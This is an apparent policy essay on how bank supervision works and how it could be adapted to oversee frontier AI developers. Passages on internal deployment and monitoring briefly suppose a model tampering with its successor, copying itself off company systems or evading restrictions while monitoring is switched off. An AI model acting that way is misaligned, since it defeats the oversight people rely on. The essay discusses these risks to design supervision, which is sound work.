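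The reviewers also worried that examiners who stayed with one bank for many years grew stale and too familiar with its managers. Moving the examiners' desks out of the bank would do little about this, because the problem comes from assigning them to a single bank for so long. Rotating them periodically to other banks would do more. The review relied on professional judgement from a visit of little more than a week, and it did not compare how resident and non-resident teams performed. The reviewers came from countries whose banks had survived the crisis well, but those banks may have been safer for reasons unrelated to where examiners sat.

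The OCC then planned to reduce the number of examiners on site at large banks, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. In October 2025 it reorganised its supervision staff and created a separate group for the largest and foreign-owned institutions (OCC, 2025). The OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institutions* still describes a continuous on-site presence at these institutions. The recent changes in American supervision therefore concern staffing, reporting lines and the scope of examinations more than where examiners work.

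Supervisors can oversee a bank closely without being based there, as they do in Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, assigns staff to each major bank, but they work mainly from the authority's offices and visit when they need to. This approach works only if they make those visits. In *The Limits of Supervising at a Distance*, Santoni (2026) argues that on-site inspections remain essential, and notes that the IMF and the World Bank have repeatedly found them to be among the weakest parts of bank supervision. He runs an inspection section at the ECB, so he has a stake in the argument, but the finding he cites comes from outside it.

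The case for stationing supervisors on site is strongest in nuclear power, because inspectors at a plant can physically see much of what could go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, where they can walk into the control room, watch a safety test or look at a leaking valve. A bank's risks are mostly in its contracts, data and decisions, which supervisors can study from another building. The same is true of an AI developer, except that the protection of its model weights depends partly on locks, guards and machines.

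### A team for one AI developer

A dedicated team for a frontier developer might have 13 people, close to the New York Fed's average when risk specialists are not counted. The table is a sketch, and the right number would depend on how many models the company trained and how freely it shared information.

| Role | Staff | Main work | Where they would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and deputy | 2 | Deal with the chief executive and board; bring the team's conclusions together | The agency's office |
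| Evaluation scientists | 4 | Test models and check the company's own tests | The agency's office for ordinary tests; the company for tests that need the weights |
| Security specialists | 2 | Check who can reach the weights, and how the company would detect theft | Often at the company and its data centres |
| Training specialists | 3 | Follow training runs and the use of unreleased models inside the company | A desk at the company during important runs |
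| Governance specialists | 2 | Follow release decisions, safety commitments and staff incentives | The agency's office, with visits for meetings |

With teams of that size, supervising the five to ten American developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count would take 65 to 130 people, plus any specialists who worked across companies. Whether a government could hire them is a harder question than how to organize them.

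The specialist groups could follow the Federal Reserve's model. One group would compare companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, another their security for model weights, a third their training and internal use of models, and a fourth their governance. A containment group would replace the Fed's recovery and resolution group and assess whether a company could quickly shut down a misbehaving model and keep its weights safe in a bankruptcy. A monitoring group without the power to issue findings would study incidents and new research.

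Comparing companies would matter even more than it does in banking. Suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One gives its model a list of written questions, while the other has trained biologists work with its model for three weeks. Both report finding no serious risk. Each dedicated team might accept its company's method as reasonable, and only someone who had seen both would realise how much less the written test can show.

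Specialists who move between rival companies would also learn valuable secrets about each one. Bank examiners do too, but a new AI training method could be worth more to a competitor than a rival bank's risk limits. An agency could reduce the danger of leaks by letting the specialist groups see every company's safety tests and security arrangements, while keeping details of training methods within the dedicated team unless a particular risk required sharing them.

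The procedure for dissent is worth copying almost unchanged. Bank examiners can use accepted measures to argue about a liquidity model, whereas AI scientists may disagree about what a test even measures. If a committee reduced such a dispute to a single reassuring rating, it would lose the most useful thing it had learned. A written record of dissent would also let the agency check, after an incident, whether someone had seen the danger and what reasons colleagues gave for overruling them.

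Embedded evaluators could do much of their work outside the company, reading most documents, interviewing managers and running ordinary tests from their own office through a secure connection. Several leading developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so one shared office there could serve several teams and meet the 2013 reviewers' condition that an office have enough staff to be worthwhile.

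The exceptions are mainly for security reasons. Remote access made residence less necessary at banks, but at an AI developer, each outside connection to the systems that hold the weights gives a thief another way to reach them. Tests that alter the weights or remove a model's safeguards should therefore take place on the company's own machines, with supervisors in the room. Security specialists also need to see in person how staff enter restricted areas and handle equipment. During a major training run or an incident, a supervisor on site could question engineers as they decide whether to continue, instead of reading their explanation a week later.

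Even a supervisory team with desks inside the developer would need an office elsewhere for some conversations. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a test result, for example, may not want them to see her walk into the supervisors' room.

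## A year of monitoring, meetings and examinations

A dedicated supervisory team follows its bank through a yearly cycle of planning, monitoring, examination and rating. Under the older method, which Eisenbach and colleagues found still in use at smaller banks, examiners reviewed the whole bank once a year and judged its condition as of a single date. The largest banks change a lot between annual reviews, so their supervisors work year-round and study a few chosen activities in depth.

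A hypothetical bank trades contracts linked to electricity and gas prices. In nine months its energy desk doubles its staff and triples its positions. The desk is making money and nobody has broken a rule, but the supervisors still want to know whether the bank's controls have kept pace. They ask whether someone outside the desk sets the limit on how much it can lose, and what happens when a trader exceeds that limit.

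### The plan for the year

The GSIB program's operating committee approves the plans for all eight banks together, so that it can see the risks they share as well as those of each bank. Law, guidance or program policy fixes part of every plan, including yearly reviews of capital, liquidity and the board's effectiveness. For the rest, the Federal Reserve has its staff look for topics that already worry them, that an incident or another regulator has brought to light, or that nobody has examined recently. The energy desk would qualify because it already worries the staff. If its growth became obvious only in March, the team could still add an examination with senior officers' approval.

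Michael Hsu, who led the program before he became acting head of the OCC, thinks this process suffers from inertia. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he writes that most priorities carry over from the previous cycle, with perhaps one added or dropped. He thinks that worked reasonably well while banking changed slowly.

### Reports and meetings

Between examinations, supervisors read many of the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the bank's own managers use. A daily report might list the energy desk's positions and any limits its traders exceeded. The risk committee's monthly papers might explain why managers raised one of those limits, and a quarterly report might give internal audit's opinion of the desk.

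Supervisors also meet regularly with the heads of business lines, risk management, internal audit and the treasury, which manages the bank's funding. They speak with directors and with specialists several levels below them. A specialist on the supervisory team might ask the desk's risk manager how she concluded that the new limit was safe. Her answer may reveal more than the committee paper, which probably records only her approval. Eisenbach and colleagues also describe weekly meetings at the New York Fed, where analysts with the same specialty compared what they were seeing at different banks.

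If the supervisors do not understand energy trading well enough to know what to ask, they can begin with what the Federal Reserve calls a topical study. This may be only a series of meetings at one bank, and it cannot lead to a formal criticism. Afterwards, the team may propose an examination or decide that it does not need one.

### Why monitoring stays separate from examination

All of this reading and talking counts as monitoring. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisors may use what they learn from monitoring to change a bank's rating, but the GSIB program has chosen to base ratings only on examinations of one or several banks. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* likewise states that findings generally come from examinations, and it describes monitoring as a way to stay aware of a bank's activities and decide where examiners should look.

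The official explanation is that monitoring is not meant to assess the bank. A better justification is that a formal criticism can cost a bank a lot of money, so it should rest on tested evidence. When the energy desk's daily report shows a string of exceeded limits, the cause might be reckless trading, a limit set too low or a fault in the reporting software. An examiner can find out which. Separating monitoring from examination probably also helps conversation, since a risk manager may be more willing to admit a doubt if it will not appear in a letter to the board.

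A supervisor who is already fairly sure of a problem must still set up an examination before the bank receives a formal finding, which causes delay. For such cases, the Federal Reserve allows an expedited examination, with three to five examiners, a narrower set of questions and an email in place of the formal opening letter. Examiners may test fewer transactions or none. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the boundary between monitoring and examinations was less clear in practice. The New York Fed's teams did a good deal of "enhanced" monitoring, in which they investigated one concern at length, and it could be hard to decide whether such work should become an examination.

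### An examination from first memo to last letter

Hsu writes that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people and take six to twelve weeks. The preparation and the correspondence afterwards make the whole process much longer. The table applies the Federal Reserve's timetable to the energy desk, assuming that the examiners start on 7 June and need just under four weeks for their main work.

| Phase | Date | Step | Federal Reserve timing |
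|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 15 March to 12 April | The lead examiner begins planning | 8 to 12 weeks before the start |
| | 18 April | Program leaders review the scope memo | At least 50 days before |
| | 1 May | The dedicated team sends the bank an entry letter | At least 37 days before |
| | 31 May | The bank supplies the documents | About a week before |
| Execution | 7 June to 2 July | Examiners hold meetings and test transactions | Varies |
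| Conclusion | 9 July | Each examiner drafts a memo | Within 7 days of the close |
| | 23 July | The lead examiner drafts a summary | Within 21 days |
| | 6 August | Senior supervisors debate the proposed findings | About 35 days after the close |
| | 31 August | The bank receives the supervisory letter | Within 60 days |
| Follow-up | 15 October | The bank submits a plan to fix the problems | Within 45 days of the letter |
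| | 14 November | Supervisors reply to the plan | Within 30 days of receiving it |

The scope memo breaks a general concern into specific questions and assigns each one to an examiner. One examiner might have to find out who can raise the energy desk's loss limit, and another whether anyone independent checks the prices at which traders value contracts that rarely change hands. The memo also describes how the examiners will choose their samples. The bank then receives an entry letter listing what the examiners will review, the documents they need and the people they want to meet.

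Suppose the desk exceeded its limits 60 times in six months, and the daily reports marked every case as approved. The examiners trace each approval back to the original messages. They find that in 14 cases the head of the desk approved the trade himself after it was made, although the bank's policy requires the risk department to approve it beforehand. The examiners could not have found this in the daily reports, which recorded that an approval existed but not who gave it or when.

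At the end of this work, the lead examiner meets the bank to clear up facts and mention possible concerns. Each examiner then writes an internal memo, which the bank never sees and nobody else may change in substance. Every question receives an answer of satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. Senior supervisors debate the proposed findings, often comparing them with similar problems at other banks, and the bank hears the results at a formal exit meeting. Randall Guynn and Julie Williams, who run the Federal Reserve's supervision division, added a safeguard for banks by telling examiners in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the criticisms in the written report should not differ materially from those they gave at the exit meeting.

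During the follow-up, one supervisor tracks the bank's progress and updates the record at least every 90 days. Once the bank's internal auditors are satisfied that the desk has fixed its approvals, the Federal Reserve can verify the fix in a short examination, which usually takes one to three people no more than ten working days. Guynn and Williams have limited this step, so supervisors should now normally accept the internal auditors' check if it is sound, and repeat the work only where internal audit is weak, absent or has not done the check.

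The cycle ends with the annual assessment, a letter that gives the bank its ratings and summarizes the year's findings, including the energy desk's problem.

### Examining several banks at once

The energy desk's supervisors might learn more by asking the same questions at all eight banks. In a horizontal examination like this, either one team visits every bank or separate teams work from the same questions. The Federal Reserve prefers one team when an activity is new and supervisors know little about it, because the same people can see the whole range of practice. It prefers to examine a single bank when supervisors already know that range, when the answer depends on close knowledge of the bank, or when the matter is urgent.

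Suppose six banks have software that blocks a trade above the limit, while two let the trader go ahead and ask for approval afterwards. An examiner who saw only one of those two might accept its explanation that energy markets move too fast for software to block trades. An examiner who had also seen the other six would know this is untrue. Comparing banks can also reveal a danger that no single bank could see, such as all eight relying on the same outside company for electricity prices.

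The program used to build its yearly plan around these examinations. Guynn and Williams now forbid them unless the deputy director of supervision finds that the benefits to the banks' safety or to financial stability outweigh the costs. They also tell examiners to measure each bank against supervisory expectations rather than the best practice in the group, and to show the banks confidentially how they compare.

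The rule against using the best bank as the standard is fair where expectations are clear, since a bank can be safe without being the safest of eight. For frontier AI, the rule would remove one of the few standards available. No regulator has settled how long a company should test a model before letting it run unattended on internal systems, so an examiner would have little to refer to except what the most careful developer does. But the developers may all be careless, and if a supervisor pushed them all towards one method, they would all miss the problems that method misses. Showing companies the comparison is a better idea to copy, though with so few developers, each could often guess which rival had which practice.

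### The European review

In the ECB's yearly supervisory review and evaluation process, the joint supervisory team assesses and scores the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, the risks to its capital, and the risks to its liquidity and funding. The results inform a decision that can require the bank to hold more capital or correct its practices.

In the European program, unlike the American one, ordinary off-site work counts directly towards the scores. The ECB calculates preliminary scores from data that banks report in a standard form, and the supervisory team then adjusts them within limits, based on its meetings and analysis through the year. If the energy desk's losses suddenly became more volatile, the team could worsen the bank's score for market risk without first inspecting the desk on site.

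A separate team carries out each on-site inspection and writes a report, and the bank can comment on a draft. The supervisory team then decides what the bank must do about the results and takes them into account in the yearly review. An inspection can take months, so its results may affect the following year's scores instead of the current ones.

To make the review less repetitive, the ECB now lets supervisors spread some assessments over several years and concentrate each year on a bank's most important risks. In May 2024 it announced further reforms intended to shorten the yearly process, tie inspections more closely to it and simplify decisions. European and American supervisors have thus both concluded that they were spending too much time on routine work. The European method is faster because supervisors can change a score using evidence from monitoring, without a further examination.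 But it depends on years of standard, comparable data, which AI developers do not yet produce.

### The same information at an AI developer

Most of what a bank supervisor reads in a year has a fairly close counterpart at a frontier AI developer.

| At a bank | At an AI developer | What a supervisor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Daily positions and exceeded limits | Logs of how staff and AI agents use models inside the company | Which models work unattended, what systems they can reach and how often a safeguard stops them |
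| Papers for the risk committee | Internal risk reports to the company's leaders | What the leaders knew when they approved a decision |
| Results of the bank's own risk models and stress tests | Evaluation results, including tests that staff repeated or abandoned | Whether the published results are typical |
| Internal audit's working papers | Safety staff's working papers, such as raw transcripts and early drafts | How strong the evidence was, and who disagreed |
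| News of new products and changes of strategy | Notice of training runs and internal deployments | What to examine next |

The match is closest for documents that managers use to make decisions. If a safety team warns that a model tried to get around its restrictions, and the final paper for the chief executive mentions only "minor anomalies", a supervisor can compare the two, just as a bank examiner compares the energy desk's messages with its daily report.

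Usage logs are harder to check than a bank's position reports. The figures in a position report have agreed meanings, and outsiders hold matching records because every contract has another party that knows what it is owed. An AI developer's logs may contain millions of conversations and actions, and nobody outside the company has a copy. A supervisor could partly make up for this by comparing the logs with records of computing power. If the logs for March account for 70% of the computing time the company used that month, the supervisor can ask what the remaining 30% was used for. It might have been routine maintenance or an unreported training run.

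A duty to notify the supervisor of training runs and internal deployments would need limits. Researchers at a large developer may start many small experiments in a day, and a supervisor notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices. The duty could apply when a run passes a set size, or when people outside the team that trained a model first use it.

### Models that stay inside the company

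A check tied to public release misses models in internal use, as Wills noted, though release is an attractive trigger because it has a date and affects many people. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, starts using it in February to write code for the next model, and releases it in July after an outside test in June. Nobody outside the company would have examined the model during its first four months of internal work. If the developer kept the model solely for its own research, the test would never take place.

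During those months, the model may have access to research code, powerful computers and the systems that train its successor, none of which customers can reach. A flawed model could plant errors in the next one, or copy itself to a computer the company does not control. Anyone who stole its weights would get a model without the safeguards the company was still adding for customers. Internal use also gives the developer a head start over its rivals, which is a reason to start it early.

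The energy desk had no release date either. Its risk grew a little with every trade, so a supervisor who waited for the bank to seek approval for a new product would have had nothing to examine. An AI supervisor would similarly need to follow a model from training onwards, and to examine it again when the company gives it more freedom, even if the model has not changed.

### Who decides what supervisors see

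People who favour supervision often argue that unpredictable requests are harder to game than fixed reports. If a bank must report its positions on the last day of each quarter, its energy desk can reduce them that day and rebuild them the next morning. It cannot do this if the supervisor may ask for the positions on any day. Similarly, an AI developer that knows which questions a safety test contains can train its model to answer them well. It would have more trouble preparing for a supervisor who writes new questions or asks for the logs from a randomly chosen week.

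The argument is sound, but it fits bank examinations less well than one might expect, because the entry letter gives the bank at least 30 days' warning and lists the documents the examiners want. Most of the unpredictability comes from monitoring, when a supervisor can call the bank, and from the questions examiners ask after reading the first documents. An AI regime that copied only the formal examination would lose much of the advantage its supporters expect.

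A deeper objection is that even a supervisor who may ask for anything will mostly read what the company has chosen to compile. About twenty Federal Reserve staff cannot go through the records of a bank with roughly 200,000 employees, so they rely on its summaries, committee papers and internal auditors. American procedure reinforces this reliance. Federal Reserve staff who want to put identical questions to two or more banks within a year may need special approval during the yearly planning, but there is an exception for reports that the banks already produce for their own use. Managers who want to hide something can leave it out of those reports or settle it in an unrecorded conversation.

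A company that does this takes a risk, because supervisors will be back next month and a single omission, if discovered, can lead to a much more intrusive examination. Supervisors can also check the summaries against other sources, including other agencies, rival firms and the company's own auditors. Testing a sample of raw records, as the examiners did with the 60 approvals, is probably the best defence. The objection does not defeat the case for choosing supervision over fixed reporting, because fixed reporting depends even more on what the firm compiles. But it is a reason not to copy the Federal Reserve's greater reliance on internal audit when supervising AI developers, at least until they have internal auditors with a comparable record.

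Sampling would matter even more at an AI developer that uses one of its own models to read the logs and flag suspicious behaviour. The supervisor would then depend on what the model flags as well as what managers pass on. Reading several hundred randomly chosen unflagged records each month would give a rough idea of how much the model misses.

### Keeping up with the models

A yearly cycle may be too slow for AI. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) estimates that time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, double about every 3.6 months. If that trend held for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold, so a supervisor who planned the year around models with a 27-hour time horizon would end it examining models with a time horizon of about 270 hours.

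The energy desk's timetable shows a similar problem with a single examination. Supervisors reviewed the scope memo on 18 April and sent the letter on 31 August, 135 days later. Time horizons would grow about 2.3-fold in that period, and almost fourfold by 14 November, when supervisors replied to the bank's plan. A letter to an AI developer might therefore describe a model that the company had already replaced.

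A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the danger, and some findings would stay useful as models improve. A finding that too many employees can copy a model's weights, for example, matters whichever model is on the servers. Other findings would go out of date in ways that are easy to miss. A rule that an engineer must read the full record of each task may work when a model runs for an hour, but fail when it runs for a week and produces more text than anyone could read. An AI supervisor should therefore spend relatively more time on controls than on individual models, and assess how capable a model could become before each control stops working.

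Several steps could also be much shorter. A supervisor with standing access to a developer's documents would not need to wait 30 days for the company to collect them. With a week of preparation, two weeks of examination and two weeks to write the letter, the whole process would take 35 days. Time horizons would grow by about a quarter in that period. The supervisor could give the company a few days to take temporary precautions, such as cutting a model's access to the internet, and longer to design a lasting fix.

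The review of findings is the riskiest part to cut. Hsu writes that before the 2008 crisis, teams for individual banks had much more freedom, applied different standards and often believed that their own bank was above average. The committees that later corrected this made supervision more consistent but slower. One way to get both consistency and speed would be to let a team issue an urgent provisional finding at once, have supervisors of other companies review it within two weeks, and withdraw it if they disagreed.

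Other work could start in response to events instead of waiting for the plan. An AI supervisor might open a short examination when a company begins an unusually large training run, lets a new model work unattended, gives an existing model access to more sensitive systems, or sees a sudden jump in a dangerous ability. Bank supervisors already do something similar. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Monitoring and Analysis Program Operating Manual* (2026) describes a procedure called Event Response, in which monitoring staff coordinate information and analysis across the program when outside risks change significantly. Hsu wants to go further and set priorities continuously. He would leave checklist items to automated monitoring, follow moderate risks through the bank's own reports, and save full examinations for the most serious risks.

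Working this way requires spare staff. *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, a study of Federal Reserve supervisors' working hours, found that supervisors shift their time between banks in periods of stress, and interprets this as evidence that they are in limited supply. AI companies watch each other closely, so one company's release may lead several others to speed up their own. An agency staffed only for its ordinary work would then face several urgent examinations in the same month.

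A developer could also avoid triggering an examination by widening a model's access a little each week, so that no single change seemed to call for one. A fixed review every three months would limit this gradual expansion, because the supervisor would compare the model's access with what it had a quarter earlier. Time horizons would still grow by nearly 80% between reviews.

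## How a supervisor's finding becomes a change at the firm

Examiners who find a problem at a bank can respond with escalating measures, from a remark in a meeting to a legal limit on the bank's business. They rarely begin with an order. The table shows these measures for one of the eight largest American banks.

| Measure | Who decides | What the bank must do | Can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
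| Informal comment | Any supervisor | Nothing | No, but it can argue |
| Supervisory observation | Examiners | Nothing, because an observation is not binding | No, but it can complain to senior supervisors |
| Matter requiring attention | Senior supervisors, after reviewing the evidence | Correct the problem | Yes, within the Federal Reserve |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Senior supervisors, after reviewing the evidence | Correct the problem as a priority | Yes, within the Federal Reserve |
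| Rating downgrade | The chair of the GSIB program's operating committee | Plan improvements and accept the restrictions that come with the rating | Yes, within the Federal Reserve |
| Formal enforcement order | The Board of Governors or officials acting for it, on the committee's recommendation | Obey, or face fines | Yes, at a hearing and then in a federal appeals court, unless the bank consented to the order |
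| Limits on business | The Board, usually through an order | Stop growing, or give up an activity | As for an order |

A matter requiring attention is a written finding of a problem that a bank must correct. The Federal Reserve sends it confidentially to the bank's managers and directors, and describes the problem and what would count as fixing it. Tarullo notes that supervisors issue these findings routinely and that the findings carry no immediate penalty. At the end of 2025, the eight largest banks had 121 outstanding findings, including urgent ones, an average of about 15 each.

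Orders are different because a court can enforce them. They can also limit a bank's business for years. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It lifted the limit in June 2025, once the bank had rebuilt its governance and risk controls.

### What a rating is worth

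Ratings give a bank a commercial reason to care about supervisors' criticism. The Federal Reserve grades each large banking group on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Supervisors also score each bank in the group from 1 (best) to 5 under the CAMELS system, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

A bank with a low score pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. A banking group must count as "well managed" to combine ordinary banking with investment banking, as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup do. Supervisors can also delay a merger, and Tarullo thinks banks may fix problems much more diligently when they want a merger approved.

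Until January 2026, a large banking group lost its "well managed" status if it was deficient in capital, liquidity, or governance and controls. It can now keep the status despite deficient governance and controls if its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the new definition raised the share, so the increase is weak evidence that the banks improved.

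### One finding, from letter to correction

Suppose the supervisors of the bank with the fast-growing energy desk treat its 14 improper approvals as a matter requiring attention. The bank receives their letter on 31 August. On 15 October it first proposes to retrain the traders. On 14 November the supervisors reply that training will not stop the head of the desk from approving his own trades. The bank then offers to install software that blocks any trade above the limit until the risk department approves it.

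The software costs $4 million, and no court could have made the bank buy it on the basis of a letter alone. But the bank hopes to complete a merger it expects to be worth $150 million. If its managers think ignoring the letter carries a 20% chance of a downgrade that would block the merger, ignoring it has an expected cost of $30 million. So they buy the software, even though nobody has mentioned an order.

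The software starts running in January. In March the bank's internal auditors pick 50 attempted trades above the limit and confirm that the software held every one until the risk department had decided. The supervisors check the auditors' work, find it sound and close the matter in April.

If the managers had put the chance of a downgrade at 2%, the expected cost of ignoring the letter would have been $3 million, less than the price of the software. A mild request therefore depends on supervisors' willingness to use harsher measures. When Silicon Valley Bank's models gave worrying results for liquidity and interest rate risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business. Tarullo considers this an obvious warning sign, but the supervisors did not respond quickly or forcefully.

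After its yearly review of a bank, the ECB can add pressure by setting a capital requirement for that bank alone, on top of the minimum for all banks. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €250 million more capital to meet an extra requirement of 0.25 percentage points. This makes a weakness expensive at once, whereas an American finding often costs a bank little until someone escalates it. The ECB can also impose what it calls qualitative measures, such as ordering the bank to strengthen its controls, restrict a line of business or hold back dividends. The bank can comment before the decision, ask an internal review board to reconsider it, and challenge it in the EU's courts.

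### What "unsafe or unsound" means

American agencies can issue an order against an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress never defined. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, a savings regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could, if it continued, lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage.

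In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC replaced this with a binding definition in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). A practice must still depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Violations of law remain a separate ground for action. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

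The change from "possible" to "likely" matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a practice gives a bank a 5% chance of ruin each year. Ruin is a possible consequence, so Horne's description covers the practice. But the practice will probably do no harm in any given year, so it might not count as likely to harm the bank. The agencies could still act, because a 5% chance of ruin is probably a material risk to the insurance fund.

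The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains. Guynn and Williams allow staff to issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only if a problem has caused significant harm to a bank's finances or creates a significant probability of it. For an enforcement action based on an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than normal or significant. Staff must have enough evidence to make their estimates plausible.

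### The dispute over process and risk

These thresholds are part of a wider American campaign to shift supervisors' attention from paperwork to financial risk. In a June 2025 speech that Tarullo cites, Bowman called for supervisors to focus less on processes and documentation. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff received her priorities in August, and Aiken and Williams's October memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, gave them guidance on the changes she expected. Fortune (2025) reported Bowman as saying that anchoring supervision in material financial risks would strengthen the foundation of the banking system. The Federal Reserve published an expanded version of the memo in spring 2026 and updated it again on 24 September.

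In February 2026 the Federal Reserve also began reviewing every outstanding finding about safety and soundness. By the end of March it had closed some and downgraded others to observations, and it planned to finish the rest by mid-year. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FDIC is also reviewing its older kinds of finding and will either convert them to matters requiring attention or close them. The OCC published its internal manual on these findings for the first time (Jones Day, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement*, 2026).

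The reformers argue that examiners have spent too much time on policies and documents that do little to make a bank safer. Supporters of the OCC and FDIC rule complained that a large share of findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank employees spent increasing time satisfying examiners. One supporter also objected that findings had moved decisions from public rule-making into private supervision of individual banks. For example, if examiners tell bank after bank to adopt the same committee structure, they have in effect made a rule without seeking public comment.

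Opponents reply that material financial harm appears too late to guide a supervisor. A faulty risk model may do no visible damage until a market falls, and by then the bank may already hold the assets that will make it fail. Some commenters called weak policies and procedures an early indicator of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience contradicted it. They added that examiners can still make observations about weak procedures and go further when a weakness meets the new tests.

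The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is evidence for both sides. Tarullo found that its supervisors had concentrated almost entirely on how the bank managed liquidity risk and not on its increasingly dangerous liquidity position, which is the mistake the reformers describe. But the bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed, and its managers had rewritten the assumptions of models whose results they disliked. Supervisors could have seen both of these process failures before the collapse.

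The new thresholds make it harder to act on some process findings that matter, though the reformers are right that many are trivial. Suppose the worst plausible loss on the energy desk is $400 million, or 0.2% of the bank's $200 billion of capital. The examiners would struggle to call that harm significant, so they would probably make an observation, which the bank could ignore. Yet a desk head who approves his own trades may be the first sign of a wider problem. It would be better to test whether the bank needs the failed control to notice or stop a large loss.

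Guynn and Williams also made two changes worth keeping under any threshold. Supervisors must describe a problem plainly enough for a typical bank employee to understand it and know what a fix would look like. And if a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, supervisors will normally record only an observation. That gives managers a reason to look for problems, although it may also reward a bank that pretends to discover a known problem shortly before an examination.

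Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risks badly misguided, but he accepts that supervisors sometimes insist on needless details or on one supposed best practice. He thinks supervision usually works fairly well but occasionally fails, sometimes spectacularly, under leaders of either party. Even leaders who want rigorous supervision can cause such failures by sending staff lists of priorities, because staff learn that completing the list is safer for their careers than pursuing an unexpected danger. Supervisors told him that displeasing their superiors had immediate consequences, while a future bank failure seemed unlikely.

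That account rests partly on informal conversations and on three bank failures, and looking only at failures cannot show how often supervisors prevented one. One of the modest remedies he considers is a clear procedure for escalating concerns, with named decision-makers and deadlines. He puts more hope in an AI system that would flag risks for supervisors to investigate, because it would have no career to protect, but he admits this is speculative.

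### A ladder for AI developers

Wills's plan for AI gives supervisors options ranging from informal guidance to delaying a release, requiring changes or revoking a licence. The range of measures bank supervisors use suggests that the plan needs more steps in between. A downgrade can, for example, block a bank's merger or raise its deposit insurance premiums. An AI developer has no comparable privileges to lose, so a poor rating might have no effect on it.

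An AI supervisor that could only send letters or revoke a licence would face the same problem as the early OCC, which often held back because closing a bank was too drastic. Revoking the licence of a company with hundreds of millions of users would also be drastic, and the company would know it. A statute could add intermediate measures, such as daily fines, a limit on the size of the next training run, or a ban on letting a particular model work unattended.

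Suppose supervisors learn that a developer's new model has been writing code for its successor, and that the system meant to monitor the model was switched off for nine days in one month. They could ask the company to explain, then require it to fix the monitoring within two weeks. If the company did not, they could order it to cut off the model's access to the training systems. This would delay the company's work, but its customers could keep using the older models.

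Prohibiting or delaying a release is usually easier than undoing one. Before release, intervening mainly means lost revenue and delayed benefits. Afterwards, a hospital or a bank may depend on the model, and switching it off without warning could cause harm. Supervisors could instead require the company to disable a dangerous function, limit the model to customers it has checked, or return users to the previous version. None of these measures would work once the weights were public, so supervisors would have to order any delay before publication.

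### What "unsafe" could mean for a developer

If a law copied the bank definition word for word, a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would count as unsafe only if this also threatened the developer's finances. Congress would have to replace harm to the company with harm to the public in the definition.

A law for AI developers would also have to specify how probable the harm must be. No one could show that a catastrophe was likely in the ordinary sense, so a law requiring that proof would exclude the risks that Wills most wants supervisors to watch. The reference to the deposit insurance fund is a better model because it requires only a material risk of loss. For a developer, an unsafe practice could be one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent development and presents a material risk of serious harm to the public.

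The first half of that definition is the harder one to apply. Bankers and examiners have had more than a century to agree on what prudent lending looks like, but AI developers have no comparable body of practice. At first, supervisors could hold each company to its own published safety commitments, as long as the company could not avoid a finding by weakening them. Supervisors would also need the power to set minimum standards in case those commitments were too weak.

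Most findings at an AI developer would concern process, since supervisors would usually see a missing safeguard long before they saw any harm. Supervisors can focus on material risk and still make these findings. If 30 of a company's 400 test reports lack a manager's signature, the omission probably matters little. The nine days without monitoring could matter a great deal, because nobody would have noticed if the model had tampered with its successor. A supervisor should be able to demand a correction after showing a plausible route from the failed safeguard to serious harm, without proving that the harm is likely.

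One part of the American reforms would be dangerous for an AI supervisor to copy. Guynn and Williams tell staff to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts, and to issue a new finding if the problem returns. This prevents findings from staying open for years after a bank has solved the problem. But an AI developer's safeguard may work well on one model and fail on the next, so an AI supervisor should retest important fixes whenever the developer starts using a more capable model.

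### Arbitrary power, uncertainty and widening mandates

Some people object to giving supervisors so much discretion, even if every measure on the ladder is useful. Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, but replies that much depends on how a government designs the regime and whom it hires. He would reserve supervision for cases that pass the strict test in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*.

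That reply works better for mild measures than for strong ones, because a company can dispute an unreasonable letter but cannot recover three months lost before a release. One supporter of the OCC and FDIC rule welcomed tighter limits on examiners as a remedy for "debanking", in which banks close customers' accounts, allegedly sometimes under pressure from officials. An AI supervisor could likewise use a vague safety concern to punish a developer for its politics.

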